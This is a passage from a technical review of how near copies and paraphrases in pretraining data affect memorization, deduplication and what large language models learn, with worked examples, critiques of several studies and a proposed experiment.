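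The counts also come from unusual passages. The researchers chose passages with many exact copies and did not expect random ones to have many near copies. They add that over 50 million passages in SlimPajama occur at least 100 times, but that count must include many overlapping passages from the same texts. A repeated licence of 300 tokens, for example, contains 201 different passages of 100 tokens. Without overlap, the 50 million passages and their copies would fill at least 500 billion of the collection's 627 billion tokens, which is hardly believable after deduplication. The number of distinct texts with thousands of near copies is probably much smaller than these figures suggest, and many of them will be boilerplate that nobody minds a model memorizing.

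There is independent evidence that near copies matter in ordinary pretraining. Huang and colleagues examined passages that Pythia could reproduce even though they seemed rare in its training data. For 21% of these passages, the explanation was that the training data also contained variants with different spacing, punctuation or wording, which an exact-match search had missed. Another 54% were templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt.

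### What deduplication leaves behind

Developers remove duplicates from training data to save computation and reduce memorization, usually by looking for exact matches. SlimPajama's developers compared documents by their runs of 13 units and dropped one of a pair if shared runs made up more than 80% of the distinct runs in the two documents. Suppose the units are tokens and one document is a copy of another with one token changed in every 100. Each change breaks 13 runs, so for every 100 runs in each document, 87 are shared and the pair has 113 distinct runs. The share is 87/113, or 77%, so both documents stay in the training data.

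A stricter method removes any run of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. It misses a copy of a 100-token passage if just two tokens are changed, one about a third of the way through and the other about two thirds. By the measurements on GPT-Neo, such a copy would still have a ρ of more than 0.78. Shilov and colleagues estimate that after this deduplication, each of their passages would still have about 2,500 near copies within a distance of 20 and 6,000 within 30. These are upper estimates, because they consider only the runs that a near copy shares with the original passage. Thousands of copies of one template also share runs with each other, so a full deduplication would remove more of them.

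Filtering on a shorter run catches more near copies, but it also deletes more ordinary text, which can leave the rest of a document incoherent. Even at 20 tokens, which the researchers use to approximate how developers remove test questions from training data, thousands of near copies remained at distances of 20 to 50. Slightly different versions of a test question can therefore pass the filter and still improve a model's score on the original.

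Near copies also weaken Goldfish Loss, a safeguard that leaves some tokens out of the training loss so that a model never learns a complete passage. It chooses those tokens by a calculation on the preceding 50, so exact copies of a passage always have the same tokens left out. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a set of open models, describes how this fails when the copies differ slightly. Changing a single token can change which of the next 50 are left out, so the model may learn from one copy the tokens that were left out of another.

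Altered copies also make it unclear what it means for a text to be "in" the training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes counting a passage as training data if the collection contains a passage of the same length within some chosen distance of it. This avoids calling a passage unseen because of one changed comma. But the effect of near copies has no natural cut-off, at least in GPT-Neo, where ρ declines smoothly from 0.90 with one token replaced to 0.40 with 25 and 0.08 with 75.

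## Whether larger models learn the same thing from a paraphrase

Shilov and colleagues tested paraphrases only on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, where paraphrases made the original wording more predictable by far less than exact copies did. A more capable model might connect two texts with the same meaning even if they share few tokens. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens, and that as models become more capable, a translation in the training data works increasingly like a second copy of the original. They have fairly good evidence that texts with the same meaning affect larger models more similarly, but much weaker evidence that the effect comes close to that of a second copy.

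### What a gradient measures

The gradient of the loss on a text is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction. If *g<sub>x</sub>* is the gradient for a text *x* and η is the step size, one step of training on *x* changes the loss on another text *y* by about

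$$L_y(\theta - \eta g_x) - L_y(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_x \cdot g_y$$

where θ stands for the parameters. The dot means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

In an invented example, a model has only two parameters, and its loss gradients are (3, 4) for an English article, (4, 3) for the article's French translation and (4, −3) for an unrelated article. One training step on the English article, with a step size of 0.01, lowers the loss on that article by 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 and the loss on the translation by 0.24. The loss on the unrelated article doesn't change.

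Cosine similarity divides the product by the lengths of both lists, so only their directions matter. It is 0.96 for the article and its translation, 0 for the unrelated pair, and 1 for two identical texts. All this holds for one small step. Over thousands of steps, the gradients change, and most optimizers rescale them.

### Gradients for altered and translated documents

Kazdan and colleagues took 1,000 educational web pages, cut each to at most 2,000 tokens, and altered them in six ways. They replaced 5% of characters at random, deleted 5% of words, capitalised every other character, or translated the page into Chinese, French or German with Google Translate. They then compared the gradient for each page with the gradient for its altered version, using models of several families and sizes. They used pairs of unrelated English pages as the baseline.

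In smaller or weaker models, several of the alterations left the gradients from a page and its altered version no more similar than those from two unrelated pages, and some left them less similar. The gradients evidently depended on surface features such as language and capitalisation. In more capable models, the gradients from a page and its altered version were consistently more similar than those from unrelated pages. The AUC for telling the two kinds of pair apart was near 0.5 early in training and then rose, and larger models reached a given value in fewer steps.

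The translations are the most informative test of whether a model learns meaning. A page and its Chinese translation share little beyond numbers and some names, while two English pages share many common words, so a translation starts at a disadvantage against the baseline. The other edits are weaker tests. Deleting 5% of words leaves nearly all the wording in place, and alternating capitals changes most of the tokens but none of the letters, so a model could pass that test by learning how its tokens are spelled. None of the six edits is a paraphrase in the same language.

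The baseline also doesn't control for topic. A page and its translation share a subject, such as volcanoes, but two random pages rarely do. Comparing each page with a translation of a different page on the same subject would show how much of the similarity comes from topic alone.

A high AUC doesn't mean that a translation acts like a copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unrelated pages have an average similarity of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that translations average 0.12 with a similar spread. The AUC is then practically 1, but 0.12 is far below an exact copy's similarity of 1.

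The paper's own model of gradients offers a better measure. It treats each gradient as the sum of a part common to all texts, a part that depends on meaning and a part specific to the wording. Let ρ be the share of the meaning part in the squared length of the gradient after removing the common part. If the parts are independent and the gradients about equally long, ρ follows from the average similarity *c*<sub>same</sub> for equivalent texts and *c*<sub>unrelated</sub> for unrelated ones:

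$$\rho = \frac{c_{\text{same}} - c_{\text{unrelated}}}{1 - c_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

In the invented example, ρ is 0.07/0.95, or about 7%. A ratio like this, and how it changes with model size, would be much more informative about duplication than the AUC is.

### Earlier evidence from influence functions

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, had already seen a shift from shared tokens to shared themes in models of 810 million to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how much one more copy of a training passage *m* would raise the log probability of a given output *q*:

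$$I(m) = g_q^{\top}\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, g_m$$

Here *g<sub>q</sub>* and *g<sub>m</sub>* are the gradients of the loss on the output and on the passage. The matrix *G* describes how strongly the model's predictions change when its parameters change, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. Without the middle term, the expression would be the product of two gradients from above. The middle term gives less weight to parameter changes that would greatly alter the model's other predictions.

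Grosse and colleagues searched at least 10 million training sequences for those with the most influence on particular outputs. Some of the passages they show are:

| Output | Influential passage, 810 million parameters | Influential passage, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Solution to a sum about selling clips | Court document about clips in an elevator accident | Worked calculation of an average number of friends |
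| Search program with uninformative variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | The same search method in another programming language |
| Refusal to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | Comment containing "a race to the bottom" | Discussion of how to design an AI agent's goals |
| Completion naming the usual measure of inflation | Text that names the Consumer Price Index | Text that names the Consumer Price Index |

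For simple facts like the last one, even the smallest model drew on passages that contained the needed information.

Single passages also mattered less in the largest model. The comment with "a race to the bottom" had an influence of 0.681 on the 810-million-parameter model, enough to roughly double the probability of the whole output. The passage about AI goals had an influence of 0.126 on the largest model, enough to raise the probability by 13%. Capable models seem to learn such outputs from many loosely related passages, so one paraphrase may add little even when the model connects it with the original.

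The researchers took the ten most influential English passages for two outputs, translated the prompts and outputs into Korean and Turkish, and recalculated the passages' influence. After translation, the influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size. But the researchers chose the ten passages separately for each model. The smallest model's passages were selected largely because they shared English words with the prompts and outputs, so they were bound to lose their influence on a Korean text. Using the same passages for every model would separate the effect of model size from the effect of how the passages were chosen.

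Even in larger models, a passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the output. When the order was reversed, the influence fell almost to zero. So "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" should help a model complete "The capital of Canada is", while "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" should hardly help. The two sentences state the same fact, but only the first trains a left-to-right model to predict "Ottawa" from "Canada". Many ordinary paraphrases, such as changes from active to passive, reverse the order in this way.

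These are estimates, since nobody retrained the models with and without the passages. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame approximation errors, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning and, more fundamentally, that a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour. The fine-tuning problem doesn't apply to Grosse and colleagues, who studied pretrained models, but the other two do. Kazdan and colleagues avoid approximating *G* by comparing gradients directly, so their agreement on the trend with size adds some support, although the third problem still applies to their method.

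### Near neighbours among 192 million documents

If capable models treat equivalent documents as partial duplicates, the number of such documents matters. Kazdan and colleagues used a small model to convert 192 million educational web pages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content. The developers of the collection had already removed duplicates. The researchers drew random samples of 10,000 to 100 million pages and measured how similar each page was to its nearest neighbour in the sample.

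In samples of up to about a million pages, the distance to the nearest neighbour shrank slowly and regularly as the sample grew. Beyond about 10 million pages, it shrank much faster. In a collection of 44 million machine-written pages, this change came at about a tenth of the sample size, which suggests that synthetic text is less varied.

Kazdan and colleagues conclude that large collections contain many more repeated meanings than small ones would suggest. But sampling alone could produce much of the pattern. Suppose a page has exactly one close relative among the 192 million. If the page is in a sample of 10,000, the chance that its relative is too is about 0.005%. The chance rises to 0.5% for a sample of a million and 52% for 100 million. Close pairs are therefore almost absent from small samples and suddenly common in large ones, even though their number in the collection never changes.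 Larger samples do contain more close pairs, as Kazdan and colleagues claim, but the sharp bend doesn't show that the web repeats more meanings as one collects more of it.

Pages that share a template or most of their wording also have similar embeddings, and Shilov and colleagues found many such near copies in another deduplicated collection. The analysis therefore can't show how many of the neighbours are true paraphrases.

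### Training with limited unique data

Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to recognise equivalent documents reliably, so they used exact repeats as a substitute. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random, with replacement, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million unique pages. As a baseline, they trained the same models with almost no repeats. They express the penalty for repetition as the percentage increase in loss over the baseline, so a rise from 3.0 to 3.3 is a 10% penalty.

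The smallest models had about the expected loss even with small pools, while the penalty grew rapidly for the larger ones. A developer who extrapolated from the small runs would therefore have predicted too low a loss for the large ones. The researchers fitted the penalty Δ with

$$\Delta \approx a\, C^{\beta} K^{-\gamma}$$

where *C* is the amount of computation, *K* is the number of unique documents, and *a*, β and γ are constants. γ came out close to 1, so halving the pool roughly doubles the penalty. The formula predicted the final losses with an average error of 0.77%, or 0.90% when the researchers estimated *K* from embeddings instead of using its true value.

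The larger models also trained on each page more times, so the runs don't show that model size by itself makes repetition harmful. The researchers gave each model the amount of text considered optimal for its size, usually about 20 tokens per parameter. If pages average 1,000 tokens, the smallest model trained on about 680,000 pages and the largest on about 6.9 million. With a pool of 100,000 pages, the smallest model trained on each page about 7 times and the largest about 69 times.

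A formula in which the penalty depended only on the amount of reuse underestimated the penalty for the largest run with the smallest pool. Kazdan and colleagues take the difference as support for the idea that larger models are more sensitive to meaning. That doesn't follow for these runs, because two exact copies of a text have the same gradient in any given model, however small, so a better grasp of meaning can't make them more redundant. A more likely cause is that larger models can memorise more of a text they read 69 times.

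Their theory does predict what would happen with real paraphrases. If a model reads *n* documents that express *K* different meanings equally often, the documents are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

independent ones. With 100 million documents and 10 million meanings, this gives 50 million if ρ is 0.1 and about 17 million if ρ is 0.5. The same collection would then be a third as large for the model that responds more to meaning. No one has yet tested this prediction by training large models on paraphrases.

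### Invented facts as copies and paraphrases

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, trained models on paraphrases and measured how well they learned individual facts rather than whole passages. They had GPT-4 write descriptions of fictional things, such as a government of Mars under a leader called Zorgon. They then continued pretraining partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, inserting each description ten times, 100 steps apart, either as identical copies or in a new paraphrase each time.

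After every step, they measured the log probability of a short phrase at the end of a test sentence. For one description, the phrase was "Zorgon's leadership". There were three kinds of test sentence:

- **Memorization:** a sentence from the description, word for word.
- **Semantic:** a paraphrase of that sentence with the same final phrase.
- **Composition:** a new sentence that requires combining several statements from the description.

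The log probability rose immediately after each insertion, then declined until the next one. With identical copies, the rise was largest on the memorization test and smallest on the composition test. With paraphrases, the gap between the memorization and semantic tests almost disappeared. This is partly a result of the design, since both test sentences are rewordings of the training text when a model is trained only on paraphrases.

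Identical copies at first gave larger gains than paraphrases in all three tests, even on the reworded sentences. They also led to faster forgetting, and after 2,000 steps, ten paraphrases had taught the 7-billion-parameter model about as much as ten copies had. Shilov and colleagues had found that, for exact wording, a paraphrase taught at most about a third as much as a copy.

To compare the rates of forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated what share of the peak gain remained after *t* further steps. It fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of *t*, and the slope measures how fast the model forgets:

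| Test | Copies, early | Copies, middle | Copies, late | Paraphrases, early | Paraphrases, middle | Paraphrases, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Semantic | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Composition | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The columns are for models already trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The logarithm must be to base 10, because with natural logarithms a model with a slope of 0.25 would lose its whole gain within about 55 steps. A slope of 0.25 therefore means the model loses a quarter of its peak gain with every tenfold increase in steps.

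Chang and colleagues conclude that paraphrases slow forgetting, and suggest this is one reason removing duplicates improves models. The results from the early and middle models support the conclusion about forgetting. But in the late model, paraphrases made no difference on the semantic test, and the model forgot composition faster after paraphrases than after copies.

The tests also lack a control for the name. A model that has just read about Zorgon ten times may give "Zorgon" a higher probability in any sentence about Mars, even where the name is wrong. Testing it on sentences about Mars that have a different right answer would show whether it had learned the fact or had only become more likely to predict "Zorgon".

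The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each insertion than the smaller one did, while a longer period of earlier training made no clear difference. This means larger models learn more from a passage in general, but not that the gap between what they learn from a paraphrase and from a copy narrows as they grow.

### Pretraining on rephrased web pages

Developers now rephrase training text to get more out of a limited supply. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model with 300 million parameters, trained with repeated passes over 200 million tokens of web text, reached a loss of 3.55 on new web text. Adding rephrased versions of each document steadily lowered the loss to 3.41, where it levelled off at about 32 versions per document. To match this without rephrasing, the model would have needed 1.48 times as much original text.

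So this small model learned something from rephrased versions that it did not learn from further exact repeats. But it learned far less per token from them than from new text. If each version was as long as the original, 6.4 billion rephrased tokens helped as much as 96 million new ones, or 1.5% as much per token.

The formula for *n*<sub>eff</sub> also predicts such a plateau, because rewriting the same documents adds no new meanings. With 33 versions of each document, counting the original, a gain of 1.48 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.65. By this rough estimate, a paraphrase was about two thirds redundant even for a model of 300 million parameters. This may still be consistent with the claim that small models' gradients depend mainly on wording, because a paraphrase in the same language, unlike a translation, keeps many of the original's words.

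The improvement may also have little to do with the rewording itself. A model that rewrites a page may add knowledge from its own training or give the page a clearer structure. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common ways to rephrase web text, as clean prose in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. Both are meant to improve the text as well as reword it, so a lower loss after training on the results can't show what a plain paraphrase contributes.

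### Reconciling the results with memory for exact wording

The studies disagree less than their conclusions do, because they measured different things:

| Study | Parameters | What it measured | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, tests of meaning | 1.3 billion | Loss on the original's exact tokens | Exact copies |
| Kazdan and colleagues, gradients | Several families and sizes | Direction of the gradient | Unrelated English pages |
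| Grosse and colleagues | 810 million to 52 billion | Estimated effect on an output | Other training passages |
| Chang and colleagues | 1 and 7 billion | Log probability of a phrase that completes a fact | Exact copies |
| *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* | 300 million | Loss on new web text | Repeats of the original text |

Suppose that training on an exact copy or on a paraphrase lowers the meaning and wording parts of a passage's total loss by these invented amounts:

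| Part of the loss on the original | Fall after an exact copy | Fall after a paraphrase | Paraphrase as a share of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 3.0 | 3.0 | 100% |
| Wording | 7.0 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Total | 10.0 | 3.5 | 35% |

Training on the paraphrase would help as much as training on a copy when the model is tested on facts, but about a third as much when it is tested on the original's exact tokens. If the gradients for the two versions have equal norms, their cosine similarity is about 0.35, which would probably be far above the value for unrelated pages. All three findings could therefore come from one model, rather than from models of different sizes.

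Grosse and colleagues calculated the influence of training passages on the output of a 52-billion-parameter model, separately for the lower, middle and upper thirds of its layers. The most influential passages for the lower and upper layers shared phrases with the output, while those for the middle layers were more often related by theme. The same training step may thus teach a model both wording and content, in partly different layers.

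Model size could still matter. A small model might fail to connect the two versions, so that a paraphrase lowers the meaning part by only 0.5 instead of 3.0. The rise in gradient similarity for translations suggests that more capable models connect them better. But the sharpest contrast, where a paraphrase had a third of a copy's effect on exact wording but about the same effect as a copy on facts, comes from models fairly close in size, with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. The difference in what the studies measured is a better-supported explanation, though not a certain one, because the two models also had different training data.

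### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would train models of perhaps 100 million to 50 billion parameters on text containing invented passages, with the same number of insertions and the same amount of other text at every size. Researchers would randomly assign each passage to one of four treatments: leaving it out, inserting exact copies, inserting paraphrases, or inserting altered versions that change the meaning but share as many tokens with the original, in the same order, as the paraphrases do. They would then measure the loss on the original and on a new paraphrase that shares few words with any version in the training data. They would also ask questions about the facts, including some to which the inserted names are the wrong answer, to check whether the model had learned the content.

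On the new paraphrase, the contribution of meaning is

$$S = \frac{L_{\text{changed}} - L_{\text{paraphrased}}}{L_{\text{absent}} - L_{\text{copied}}}$$

where each *L* is the average loss for one group. *S* is zero if only shared tokens matter. If the studies disagree only because they measured different things, *S* should already be well above zero in the smaller models and change little with size, while paraphrases remain much weaker than copies on the original's exact tokens. If larger models really do learn more of the same thing from a paraphrase, *S* should start near zero and rise with size.
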